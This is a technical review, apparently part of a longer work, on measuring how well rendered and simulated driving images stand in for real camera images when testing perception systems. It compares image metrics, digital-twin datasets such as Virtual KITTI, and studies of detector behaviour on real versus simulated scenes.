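### A box with measured walls

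Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, describe such a test at Stanford. They built a wooden Cornell box, a type of box that computer graphics researchers have long used to judge renderings by eye. White matte paper lines the inside, except for red paper on the left wall and green on the right. A lamp behind a diffusing filter shines through a hole in the top, and two blocks inside cast shadows and pick up coloured light from the walls. The team measured the spectrum of the lamp and the reflectance of the three papers, rebuilt the box as a 3D model and rendered it with PBRT. They then simulated the sensor of a Google Pixel 4a phone and compared the result with nearly unprocessed values from the real sensor, because the phone's later processing is proprietary.

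They compared the two images one property at a time. They did not expect the images to match pixel by pixel, since the blocks and the camera were never in exactly the same places as in the model.

The team placed slanted edges 30 and 50 centimetres from the camera and focused on each in turn, and the simulation predicted the blur of both edges to within a few percent. They did not know the design of the lens, so they fitted polynomials to about 128,000 rays from the supplier's "black box" model, which gives only where a ray leaves the lens if it enters at a given point and angle. In 500 evenly lit patches of the image, noise rose with brightness in much the same way in the simulation and the photograph.

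Colour was wrong at first. The team photographed a chart of 24 colour patches under three lamps, and the published sensitivities of the sensor gave values far from the measured ones. They therefore fitted a 3 × 3 matrix that mixes the predicted red, green and blue values. The corrected green value, for example, is

G′ = 0.08 · R + 0.59 · G + 0.25 · B.

The large share of blue suggests that light or charge leaks between neighbouring pixels. With the matrix, the simulated values matched the measured ones to 8.9 percent. The team fitted the matrix to these same patches, so the match is not a true prediction. In a second test, with the chart in eight positions in the image, the corrected values were again close to the measured ones on average.

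The lens model did worse on vignetting. It predicted that the light would fall by about 60 percent between the centre of the sensor and a point 3 millimetres out, but the measured drop was about 70 percent. The simulation therefore had about a third too much light at that point. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the microlenses, the tiny lenses on top of the pixels, because they had no data on them. They used the measured drop in their later calculations.

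The last test measured interreflection, the light that reaches an object after bouncing off the walls. The team moved the colour chart along the back of the box and compared the green and red values of its grey patches. The ratio of green to red was 1.08 near the red wall and 1.28 near the green wall. The simulation followed this change, but only after the team multiplied its values by a freely chosen factor, because the real chart was slightly tilted and caught more light than the simulated one. The result is therefore good evidence that the simulation reproduces the colour of the indirect light, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the strength.

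The study strongly supports using physically based rendering to predict what a camera records, provided that testers can calibrate the simulation with the real camera. Simulated images based on published data alone would have had the wrong colours and been too bright in the corners.

The box also lacks most of what makes a road difficult, since it contains only matte paper, one broad lamp and clear air. It has no traffic sign that reflects headlamp light back toward the car, no wet asphalt and no beam with a sharp cut-off. The test therefore could not have revealed the large errors that a wrong asphalt model causes in headlamp light. Lyu and colleagues mention fog, smoke and more detailed material models as future work.

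Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End CIS Digital Twin Using Lens Geometry Spectral Ray Tracing*, modelled the camera in more detail. They used the geometry and glass data of a real smartphone lens to trace light through it, then calculated how efficiently the pixels detect each wavelength in different parts of the image. This calculation might correct the kind of edge error found at Stanford. They checked the model in a similar box by comparing its edge sharpness, colour fringes, distortion and colour with those of real captures. The work is useful for camera design but leaves the same questions about roads unanswered.

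### Copies of recorded drives

Nobody can measure a public road in this way. A street has hundreds of materials, compared with the box's three kinds of paper, and many of them are on cars that drive off before anyone can measure their paint. The light also changes during the measurements. In Karlsruhe, around noon at the equinox, the tip of a 10-metre lamp post's shadow moves almost 7 centimetres a minute, so measurements taken over an hour would not describe the scene at any one moment.

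To compare rendered and real images directly, researchers build a virtual copy of a recorded drive. They place the virtual camera where the real one was, put cars in the recorded positions, and estimate the rest. Virtual KITTI, the game-engine copy of five KITTI drives, is the best-known example. Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* lists 50 videos with 21,260 frames, or ten versions of each drive. One version, the clone, imitates the original light and weather, and the others change the weather or the camera angle. Only the clone can be paired with the real recording frame by frame, which leaves 2,126 pairs. Naver Labs Europe's *Announcing Virtual KITTI 2* presents a more photorealistic version of the same drives. Newer copies cover more ground. *DrivIng* (2026), for example, includes a digital twin of the entire route on which its real images were recorded.

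In *Virtual KITTI NextGen*, Schulz, Zwick and colleagues (2025) rebuilt KITTI scenes from public map data, including OpenStreetMap. They calculated the sun's position from the time and GPS position of the recording, and rendered the scenes in Unreal Engine 5 with physically based materials and Lumen lighting. They compared the rendered images with the real frames using LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference on which lower scores mean a closer match. Their scores were as low as half those of Virtual KITTI 2. Segmentation models also lost less performance on the new images, and they conclude that LPIPS can predict how well results carry over between rendered and real images.

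The improvement is plausible, but this comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion. "Up to two times" describes the best case, not the average. The two copies also differ in layout, materials, sun and rendering engine. Any of these differences could have helped the segmentation models, whether or not it also lowered LPIPS. Correctly ranking only two datasets is weak evidence that a measure works, because a random ranking would be correct half the time.

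### Pixel error and structural similarity

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Researchers often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows of the two images:

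SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)).

Here μ is the average pixel value in a window, σ² is the variance of those values, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Two identical windows have a score of 1.

Both measures assume that each pixel shows the same point in both images. To see what happens when it doesn't, consider a row of eight pixels across a white railing in front of a dark hedge. One rendering is correct except that it is shifted by one pixel. The other shows the railing in the right position but in dull grey paint.

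| Image | Pixel values | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50, 50, 200, 200, 50, 50, 200, 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 200, 50, 50, 200, 200, 50, 50, 200 | 11,250 | 0.005 |
| Wrong paint | 50, 50, 120, 120, 50, 50, 120, 120 | 3,200 | 0.71 |

The shifted image has 3.5 times the squared error of the one with the wrong paint, and its SSIM is close to zero. For a detector, the shift should matter far less. A 40-pixel-wide box moved sideways by one pixel still has an IoU of 0.95 with its old position, whereas the grey railing has less than half the contrast of the white one. The same shift would barely affect the scores on a smooth wall, so the penalty also depends on how much fine detail the scene contains.

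In practice, rendered copies of streets have much larger errors than this. With the 1,590-pixel focal length of Synscapes, pointing the camera 0.04 degrees too far to the left shifts the picture by about one pixel. A tree 50 metres ahead that stands half a metre to the side of its true position is off by about 16 pixels. Nobody could place every branch correctly, and misalignment produces large pixel differences in fine detail such as leaves.

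Image metrics can produce a wrong ranking even when the images line up well. In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, the study of rendered laboratory dishes, Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues compared one photograph with three Blender copies of high, medium and low realism. The medium copy scored slightly better than the most realistic one on both MSE and SSIM.

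### Learned perceptual distance

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what a neural network computes from the two images instead of the pixels themselves. The network has already learned to classify photographs, so its layers respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. The distance is

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ · (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²,

where aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the normalised responses of layer l to the two images at position p, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights wₗ come from experiments in which people judged which of two altered images looked more like an original. Zero means no difference.

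In the test with the laboratory dishes, LPIPS ranked the three copies correctly, although high and medium realism were almost tied at 0.339 and 0.343. LPIPS agrees with people more often than MSE or SSIM do but, like them, depends on alignment. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested whether people notice small shifts. Participants judged an image and a copy shifted by one pixel to be the same in 81 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for identical images. The researchers then took thousands of originals, each with two altered versions, and used each measure to determine which version was closer to the original. They shifted both versions slightly and counted how often the result changed.

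| Measure | Answers changed by a shift of one pixel | Answers changed by a shift of three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| LPIPS as modified by Ghildyal and Liu | 0.7% | 1.8% |

These figures are for images of 256 by 256 pixels. At 64 by 64, a shift of one pixel changed 6.8 percent of LPIPS results and about 13 percent of SSIM results. The modified version is the better choice for rendered copies of real drives, but a tree that is off by 16 pixels has shifted much further than anything in this test.

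A second weakness remains even when the images are perfectly aligned. The weights reflect what people notice, but a perception system may react to something else. For example, a network's output can change because of faint noise that people overlook, yet may not change when the sky is a visibly different shade.

### Distances between whole datasets

Most rendered datasets have no real partner for each image. Researchers then compare the rendered images as a group with the real images as a group. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception turns every image into 2,048 numbers, known as features, and the program computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features for each group. As *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) gives it, the distance is

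FID = ‖μₓ − μᵧ‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σᵧ − 2(ΣₓΣᵧ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. FID needs no alignment at all, which is its great advantage over the measures for pairs. It ranked the three copies of the laboratory dish correctly and with clear gaps, at 123, 149 and 167. However, the researchers had cut each picture into only six pieces, far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features reliably.

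For driving images, the main problem with FID is that it mixes content with appearance. Suppose one feature is 1 for images with a high-rise building and 0 for all others. If 20 percent of the real images and 80 percent of the rendered ones show a high-rise, this feature adds (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 to the distance, even if the rendering is perfect. If the content is the same but a rendering fault lowers the feature by 0.1 in every image, the feature adds only 0.01. Removing high-rises from the rendered scenes would therefore reduce the FID more than fixing the fault.

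An experiment by Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) probably shows this effect. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, they used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which learn a 3D scene from recorded images and can then render it from new viewpoints. When they turned the virtual cameras by 90 degrees, the FID rose from 58 to 126, although the renderings did not look noticeably worse. At 180 degrees it fell to 112, probably because a camera turned halfway round looks along the road again, so the content of its images is more like that of the real ones.

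FID also has statistical faults. Its formula is exact only if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) constructed distributions that moved steadily further apart while their means and covariances stayed equal, and their FID remained zero. They also deliberately degraded an image generator. Human raters preferred the original generator's images in 92.5 percent of comparisons, but the degraded version had the better (lower) FID, at 18.4 against 21.4.

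Their replacement, CMMD, takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions. It compares the groups by the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are the features of two random real images, y and y′ those of two random rendered ones, and E denotes the average. The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. If the rendered images resemble each other more than they resemble the real ones, the distance grows. CMMD assumes no bell curve, works with fewer images and agreed with the human raters. It still mixes content with appearance, possibly even more than FID, because CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe what an image shows.

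These distances change with image content but don't show how the content differs. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues that a single global comparison overlooks the number, size and class of objects in an image. A tester can measure the content gap by comparing these properties using the labels.

FID scores from different studies are not comparable either. According to *TRIG* (2026), earlier work found that resizing and compression alone change the score, so a tester who compares JPEG photographs with lossless renderings is partly measuring the file format. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports that when the real images are very varied, FID can get worse even as the generated images improve. Large changes within one study can still be informative. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a recorded drive in the simulator CARLA and measured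 an FID of 246 between the simulated and real frames. Using a rendering model learned from the recording reduced the FID to 38.

### Separating style from content

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework*, tried to remove scene content from the comparison. They fed frames from KITTI and both versions of Virtual KITTI into an image network and checked which frames produced similar responses. Frames clustered by dataset in the early layers, but in the deeper layers real and rendered frames of the same scene clustered together. An ordinary feature distance can therefore make a clone look realistic just because it shows the same street as the real image.

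The team took the early layers and computed the Gram matrix of their responses. Its entry for two channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p. The sum records how often two patterns occur together but not where. Cutting the responses into pieces and shuffling them would leave the matrix unchanged. A second network reduces the matrix to 64 numbers, and the distance between the averages of two datasets is the style distance.

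| Dataset | Type | Style distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Real | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 0.122 |
| nuScenes | Real, not used in training | 0.143 |
| SHIFT | Rendered, not used in training | 0.210 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | Rendered | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI | Rendered | 0.316 |

The measure scores Virtual KITTI 2 as more realistic than its predecessor, although the network was never given that ranking. General measures of image quality fail to capture realism here. NIMA, for example, scored both virtual datasets higher than the real KITTI images, presumably because clean images look good whether or not they are realistic.

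However, the network's training explains part of the table. Yao and colleagues trained it to group real images together and push certain rendered datasets away from them. SHIFT was not one of those datasets, so its lower distance does not prove that it looks more real than Virtual KITTI 2. CARLA images that a neural network had altered to resemble Cityscapes scored 0.135, closer to the real average than the real photographs of nuScenes. The alteration may be extremely good, but it seems more likely that the measure mostly detects a resemblance to the two real datasets it was trained on.

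The Gram matrix retains some content, because a street with twice as many trees has more leaf texture wherever the trees stand. Yao and colleagues also left out night images and warn that the method may not separate style from content in extreme light. The method is therefore of little use for headlamp scenes, where wrong materials matter most.

### What a similar image implies for a detector

Lindström and colleagues tested whether image measures predict a detector's behaviour. They rendered 111 recorded scenes, all from daytime and without heavy rain, and ran the same detector on the real and rendered frames. They calculated how well the two sets of detections agreed in each scene, then correlated this agreement with four image measures.

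| Measure | Correlation with agreement | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.49 | 24% |
| SSIM | 0.50 | 25% |
| LPIPS | −0.66 | 44% |
| FID | −0.67 | 45% |

The last two correlations are negative because a larger distance goes with less agreement. LPIPS and FID predict agreement clearly better than pixel error does, but more than half of the variation between scenes has other causes. The relation also depends on the detector. After the team fine-tuned its detector on images with imitated rendering faults, the correlation for LPIPS weakened to −0.54.

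In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues compared real KITTI frames with their rendered Virtual KITTI 2 counterparts. They found almost no relation between the LPIPS-based similarity of the two frames in a pair and the agreement between a model's outputs on them. The correlation was −0.02 for a steering model, 0.21 for a model that marks the drivable area and −0.10 for one that finds lane lines.

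The two findings are compatible. Lindström and colleagues averaged over whole scenes, which removes much of the chance variation between frames, and their renderings ranged from very good to badly smeared. The frames of Virtual KITTI 2 all come from the same engine and have similar faults, so LPIPS has less to distinguish. Much of what it measures there may be misplaced leaves and branches, which hardly affect steering. Testers can probably use LPIPS to distinguish a bad rendering from a good one, but not to decide which frames of a reasonably good dataset to trust.

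Making a synthetic image more similar to a real one can even make the steering response less similar. In one pair of frames, Safaei and colleagues adjusted the synthetic image with an image generator. Its LPIPS distance from the real frame fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but the squared difference in steering angle rose from 0.0006 to 0.39. If the angles are in radians, the difference itself grew from 1.4 to 36 degrees.

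Averages over the whole picture are especially misleading for small objects. Suppose a rendering matches a KITTI frame perfectly except that a pedestrian is missing. If the pedestrian fills 16 by 54 pixels and differs from the background by 50 brightness steps, the MSE is

50² · (16 · 54) / (1,242 · 375) ≈ 4.6,

which gives a PSNR of 41 decibels. The scenes rendered by Lindström and colleagues mostly scored between about 20 and 32. The image without the pedestrian would therefore beat all of them, and a detector could not possibly find the person in it. Testers can reduce this problem by using the renderer's masks to compare each pedestrian, car and sign separately.

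Testers also need to know how much two real images differ. *Quantifying Fidelity* suggests setting limits from matched pairs of real images, for example at the distance that 95 percent of the pairs stay below. For a road, the pairs could come from two drives along the same street in similar light. If the rendered pedestrians differ from the real ones by more than that limit, the tester should look for a wrong material, lamp or camera setting before running the detector. The detector may respond differently to rendered and real pedestrians even when the difference is below the limit, so the tester still has to run it on both images and compare the outputs.

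## Comparing how perception systems respond to rendered and real images

A rendered image is good enough for a test if the perception system responds to it as it would to the real scene, regardless of the image's scores on image metrics. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain in perception tests, addresses both whether the gap between simulated and real conditions is measurable and whether it affects the test's conclusions. Researchers can answer the second question only by running the same system, with the same settings, on both versions of a scene.

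### One street scene, built twice

In 2020, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues marked out a two-lane city street on an indoor proving ground at a university in Ingolstadt for *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They put a dummy cyclist directly in front of a stationary test car and a soft dummy car in the oncoming lane. The test car's camera sent images to a neural network that marks free space, the part of the road where the car can drive without hitting anything. The team then rebuilt the scene in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, with the virtual camera at the same position and angle.

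The comparison measured what share of the truly free pixels the network marked as free, and what share of the occupied pixels it marked as occupied. The table gives the percentage difference between the results on real and simulated images.

| Condition in the hall | Free pixels found | Occupied pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 470 lux | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night, 13 lux | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog, visibility 20 m | 335.0% | 0.6% |

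Reway and colleagues conclude that the simulation gave valid results by day and at night, but not in fog, where the network found no free space in some simulated frames. The figure of 335 percent can't be a drop relative to the real rate, because a rate can't fall by more than 100 percent. The team probably divided by the simulated rate, in which case the network found 4.35 times as much of the free space in the real fog as in the simulated fog. The 0.6 percent in the other column isn't evidence of a good simulation, because a network that marks nothing as free labels every occupied pixel correctly in any fog.

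The network also made serious errors on the simulated images, despite the small differences in score by day and at night. In the sample frames from the daytime test, it recognised the real cyclist separately from the bicycle, but it missed the simulated cyclist and reported a nonexistent vehicle on the left kerb. At night, it did not detect the simulated cyclist at all. Missing a cyclist barely changes the score. If 700,000 pixels of an image are occupied and the cyclist covers 20,000 of them, the miss lowers the share of occupied pixels found by only 2.9 percentage points.

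Some of the differences may come from the way the team set up the simulation. An illuminance of 470 lux is typical of an office and at most a twentieth of what an overcast midday sky provides, but for the copy the team used CarMaker's ready-made daytime scene, with tall buildings in place of the hall's walls. The fog was harder still to match. In a simple exponential model, the contrast of an object at distance d falls to

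C = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where β describes the density of the fog. If visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, a visibility of 20 metres means β = 0.15 per metre, and an object 10 metres away keeps 22 percent of its contrast. With a visibility of 12 metres, it would keep only 8 percent. The researchers say that the simulator's fog model lacked the physical parameters they needed, so the simulated fog may simply have been denser than the fog in the hall.

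A companion study, *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* by Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), used an object detector from series production. The team built one scene on a proving ground, reproduced it in two simulators, and recorded video by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They then compared the detector's precision and recall (the share of objects found) on the real and simulated video. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the gap was larger at night and in rain than by day.

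In later work, Reway combined such differences into a single number, G, for tests with a camera and a radar. Engineers can feed simulated images straight into a camera's electronics or stimulate the whole sensor, usually by pointing the camera at a screen. Stimulating the whole sensor consistently gave the smaller gap. G was mostly positive, meaning that the systems did worse in simulation than on the proving ground. Reway concludes that daytime tests may justifiably move to simulation, but that tests in bad weather still need real drives until the weather models improve. The worse performance in simulation is only an average, so a system can still pass a simulated scene that it would fail on the road.

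### A junction in Eindhoven

The two proving-ground studies of 2020 each used a single scene. In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO compared larger sets of images in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They filmed a junction in Eindhoven from a fixed camera by day and at night, each in dry weather and in rain. They then rebuilt the junction in the Unity game engine from aerial images and public building models, and scattered cars and trucks at random along its lanes. For each condition, they tested two sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on 60 real frames and 1,000 simulated ones. These are the average precisions:

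| Condition | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In simulation, nightfall lowered the large detector's score by 0.17, and adding rain at night did not lower it further. On real images, nightfall lowered the score by only 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. The small detector shows the same pattern. An engineer who had only the simulated results would work on improving detection on dry nights and ignore rain, although rain at night caused most of the drop on real images.

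The closest match in the table was for the large detector on a rainy night, which scored 0.61 on the real images and 0.59 on the simulated ones. This match is misleading because the simulation made night too hard and rain too easy, and the two errors happened to cancel. A team that had filmed only on that night would have overestimated the accuracy of its simulation.

The way the team simulated the rain could explain why it had so little effect. They changed the colour and gloss of the ground to match the reflections in the real video. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* sets a much higher standard, under which simulated rain should match real rain in intensity, drop size, drop speed and distribution through the scene. For the night scenes, the team lit the junction with street lamps and headlamps and added a glow effect to imitate overexposure. Many of the extra misses were distant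 cars. Lamps set too dim or a glow set too wide would both produce such misses, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The real images for each condition come from only one 15-minute video, and each of the two night conditions has only about 200 labelled vehicles. The detector missed 22 percent of them on the dry night and 35 percent on the rainy one. This 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.4 points if every vehicle were an independent trial, but they are not all independent, because a car waiting at a red light can appear in several frames. The simulated cars were also in different places from the real ones, and the detectors often missed simulated trucks or took them for cars. Restricting the comparison to cars brought the results closer together, though most differences remained statistically significant.

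The detector made some of the same errors on real and simulated images. At both the real and the simulated junction, it reported aeroplanes in the top corners of the image, where vehicles were partly cut off, so testing in simulation would have revealed this real error.

### When the labels differ

Fokkinga and colleagues also tested both detectors on the five KITTI drives and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2. The large detector scored as follows:

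| Drive | Real | Virtual copy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street (01) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| City road and busy junction (02) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy junction, car mostly stationary (06) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road (18) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Motorway (20) | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The same drives were easiest and hardest for the detector in the virtual copies as in the real footage. The largest difference was on the crowded street, where the detector missed 12 percent of the labelled vehicles in the real frames and 32 percent in the virtual ones. This may have more to do with the labels than with the rendering. The real frames have 2,898 labelled vehicles and the virtual ones 5,327, because the renderer also labels cars that are almost completely hidden. The detector found 3,646 labelled vehicles in the virtual frames, more than the total number labelled in the real ones. In the real frames, 3,028 detections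 were counted as false alarms, but some of these were real cars that no annotator had marked.

On the forest road, both versions have 1,413 labels, but the detector produced 1,022 false alarms on the real images and 267 on the virtual ones. Fokkinga and colleagues looked at the frames and found that many cars in the real images are missing from the virtual ones. One real frame shows at least five cars, while its virtual copy shows only three. The two versions therefore differ in content, although researchers use the dataset to measure the effect of differences in appearance.

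Even the viewpoints of paired real and rendered images may not match exactly. Safaei and colleagues treat them as matching because the virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame, but Fokkinga and colleagues noticed that the virtual camera seems to tilt slightly upwards. *C-DFF* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether a system relies on the same parts of a scene in both images, warns that misaligned pairs inflate the measured difference. A tester should therefore check the pairs that disagree most before attributing the difference to the renderer.

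Statistical significance is a poor measure of how much responses to rendered and real images differ. For the large detector on drive 02, both averages round to 0.50, but the difference is still significant in a paired test. With hundreds of frames, such a test detects differences far too small to matter. It also treats consecutive video frames as independent, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant.

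### Rendering against compression

One way to avoid the labels is to treat the system's output on the real image as the correct answer for the rendered one. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Quality Matters*. They ran a YOLO detector and a segmentation network on the 2,126 KITTI frames that have virtual copies and on ten altered versions of each frame. Two versions were the rendered copies from the original Virtual KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, five were JPEGs of different quality, and three came from a neural network that compresses images.

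Under one definition, an altered image is valid only if the network performs on it exactly as it does on the real image, mistakes included. If the detector mistakes a bush for a car in the real image, it must do the same in the altered one. This requirement is sensible because an altered image on which the mistake disappears would hide a real defect.

All ten kinds of alteration failed to meet this standard. Even JPEG compression at quality 90, which shrinks the files to about a sixth of their size and is hard to notice by eye, changed the networks' output. By the same standard, compressed recordings of real drives are also invalid for testing a carmaker's software. A standard that rejects everything can't help anyone choose a simulator, so Steinhauser and colleagues suggest allowing a margin based on confidence intervals. The detector's results varied most on small objects, which is a problem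 for tests with distant pedestrians.

Compression could provide that margin. If a rendered frame changes the detections no more than the car recorder's JPEG setting does, the rendering is no worse than evidence engineers already accept. Virtual KITTI would be at a disadvantage in this comparison because its virtual copies leave out some cars and shift others, while compression leaves every car in place. Part of the disagreement in detections would therefore come from those missing and shifted cars rather than from how the images look.

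Of the ten image metrics the study also compared, LPIPS, the neural-network measure of visual difference, best predicted the networks' performance. Its correlation was −0.74 with the detector's mean average precision and −0.87 with the segmentation network's mean IoU. As in the comparison by Lindström and colleagues, the images varied widely in quality, here from lightly compressed photographs to the output of an old game engine, so the result does not show that LPIPS can rank individual frames from a single engine.

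### What the traffic-sign results show

The makers of Synset Signset Germany, the rendered traffic-sign dataset with GAN-aged sign faces, trained the same kind of network on four sets of images and tested each network on all four. GTSRB is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which consists of real photographs. CATERED is an older synthetic dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA. Sielemann and colleagues report these accuracies for the 43 sign classes in GTSRB:

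| Trained on | Tested on GTSRB (real) | Tested on Cycles images | Tested on OGRE images | Tested on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (real) | 99.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Cycles images | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| OGRE images | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 86.1% |

The Cycles images are excellent training material. A network trained on them, without any photographs of signs, classified 98.3 percent of the real signs correctly. However, the network trained on real signs misclassified 10.6 percent of the Cycles images, compared with 0.1 percent of the real photographs. Its 89.4 percent accuracy on the Cycles images would therefore greatly underestimate its performance on the road, at least for roads like those in GTSRB.

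Testing on the Cycles images also ranks the networks in the wrong order. The network trained on GTSRB is the best of the four on real signs but comes third on the Cycles images, behind the two networks trained on rendered signs. Someone choosing a network by its Cycles score would pick one that makes at least 17 times as many mistakes on real photographs as the GTSRB network. The comparison favours the networks trained on rendered images because the test images are also rendered, but developers often train on rendered images and then want to test on them too.

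The difference between training and testing is even clearer with CATERED. The network trained on CATERED reads only 76.4 percent of the real signs, so CATERED is much worse training material than the Cycles images. But the network trained on real signs does about as well on both synthetic sets once their difficulty is accounted for by comparing it with a network trained on the same set. It is 9.0 points behind the CATERED-trained network on CATERED, and 10.1 points behind the Cycles-trained network on the Cycles images. By this measure, the rendering that improved the training results by 22 points did not make the test images a closer match to real ones.

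Path tracing made little difference. The network trained on real images scored two points higher on the path-traced Cycles images than on the rasterised OGRE versions of the same scenes, and networks trained on either version did equally well on real signs. This is plausible because the signs are flat and get most of their light directly from the sky, and both versions use the same worn sign textures and simulated camera effects. The result is weak evidence for scenes such as an underground car park or a wet street at night, where much of the light reaches the camera after several reflections.

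The network may fail on different images even if its average error rates are similar. With error rates of 10.6 and 12.6 percent, it could be right on one version of a scene and wrong on the other in as few as 2 percent of cases or as many as 23 percent. Sielemann and colleagues could count these cases, because every Cycles image has a matching OGRE image of the same scene.

The drop from 99.9 to 89.4 percent reflects more than a difference in appearance between rendered and real signs. The rendered images include night scenes, overexposed signs, tree shadows and motion blur of up to 10 pixels, and some are only 22 pixels wide. A network trained on similar images classifies 99.5 percent of them correctly, so the signs are still legible. But GTSRB may contain few signs in such conditions, and the network trained on it might do just as badly on real photographs of them. Sielemann and colleagues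 interpret the low score as evidence that their dataset is a challenging and therefore useful test. They may be right, but the score could also be low partly because the rendered signs look unrealistic.

To find the cause of the drop, a tester could use the parameters saved with each image to pick out the sharp, well-exposed images that show the sign from the front. If the network trained on real images scored 99 percent on these and 80 percent on the others, hard conditions would explain most of the drop. If it scored about 89 percent on both groups, the appearance of the rendered signs would be the more likely cause.

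Testing on a second set of real photographs would also help, since a change of camera alone can lower a score. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark of simulated copies of real traffic, notes that this often happens even between two automated cars driving through the same junction. If the network trained on GTSRB lost five points on another set of photographs of signs from across Germany, only about half of its drop on the Cycles images would need an explanation beyond the change of dataset.

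### Matching situations instead of images

Most rendered datasets don't have a matching real image for each rendered one, and their content differs from that of real recordings. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) developed a method that finds similar situations in the two datasets and compares the detector's performance only on those. They used this method in their tests of individual camera effects with red and green cones.

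The program cuts a square patch, 120 pixels wide, around every cone. It compares two patches by their labels, not their colours:

S = (pixels labelled as a cone in both patches) / (pixels labelled as a cone in at least one).

Two patches count as similar if S is at least 0.8. Suppose one patch contains a single cone whose box covers 3,200 pixels. Another has an identical box in the middle and 900 pixels of a neighbouring cone's box at the edge. Then S is 3,200/4,100, or 0.78, so the program does not compare them. This is reasonable, because a neighbouring cone can make detection harder however realistic the image is.

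For each real cone, the program collects all similar patches from both datasets and records the overlap between the detector's boxes and the true boxes, measured as intersection over union (IoU). It then computes the earth mover's distance, which is the average gap between the sorted real and simulated values. The final score is the mean distance over all cones. IoU is typically around 0.8, so a distance of 0.08 means that performance differs by about 10 percent.

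The program also reports the overlap, the share of real cones that have at least one similar simulated cone. The overlap matters as much as the distance because a simulation could match reality perfectly in the 15 percent of situations it covers and provide no information about the rest. When Elmquist and colleagues compared images of a laboratory with simulated images of a hallway, fewer than 20 percent of the green cones had a match. In the hallway datasets, the more complicated arrangements were most often left out.

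The method was also tried on real and simulated versions of one drive through the laboratory, with one detector trained on real images and another trained on simulated ones. For the detector trained on real images, the real and simulated results differed very little, about as much as results from two batches of real images. The detector trained on simulated images showed a large gap. The rendering was fairly crude, with no sensor noise, blur or indirect light, but it was good enough to test how well the detector trained on real images finds brightly coloured cones.

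This is the opposite of the traffic-sign result, in which the network trained on real images did badly on rendered ones. Detecting cones on a laboratory floor is an easy task with little variety, and Elmquist and colleagues compared only matching situations, which removes most of the content gap. The traffic-sign comparison mixes easy and hard images. The gap for a given simulation therefore depends on the detector, its task and its training, so a tester can't assume that the gap measured in another study applies.

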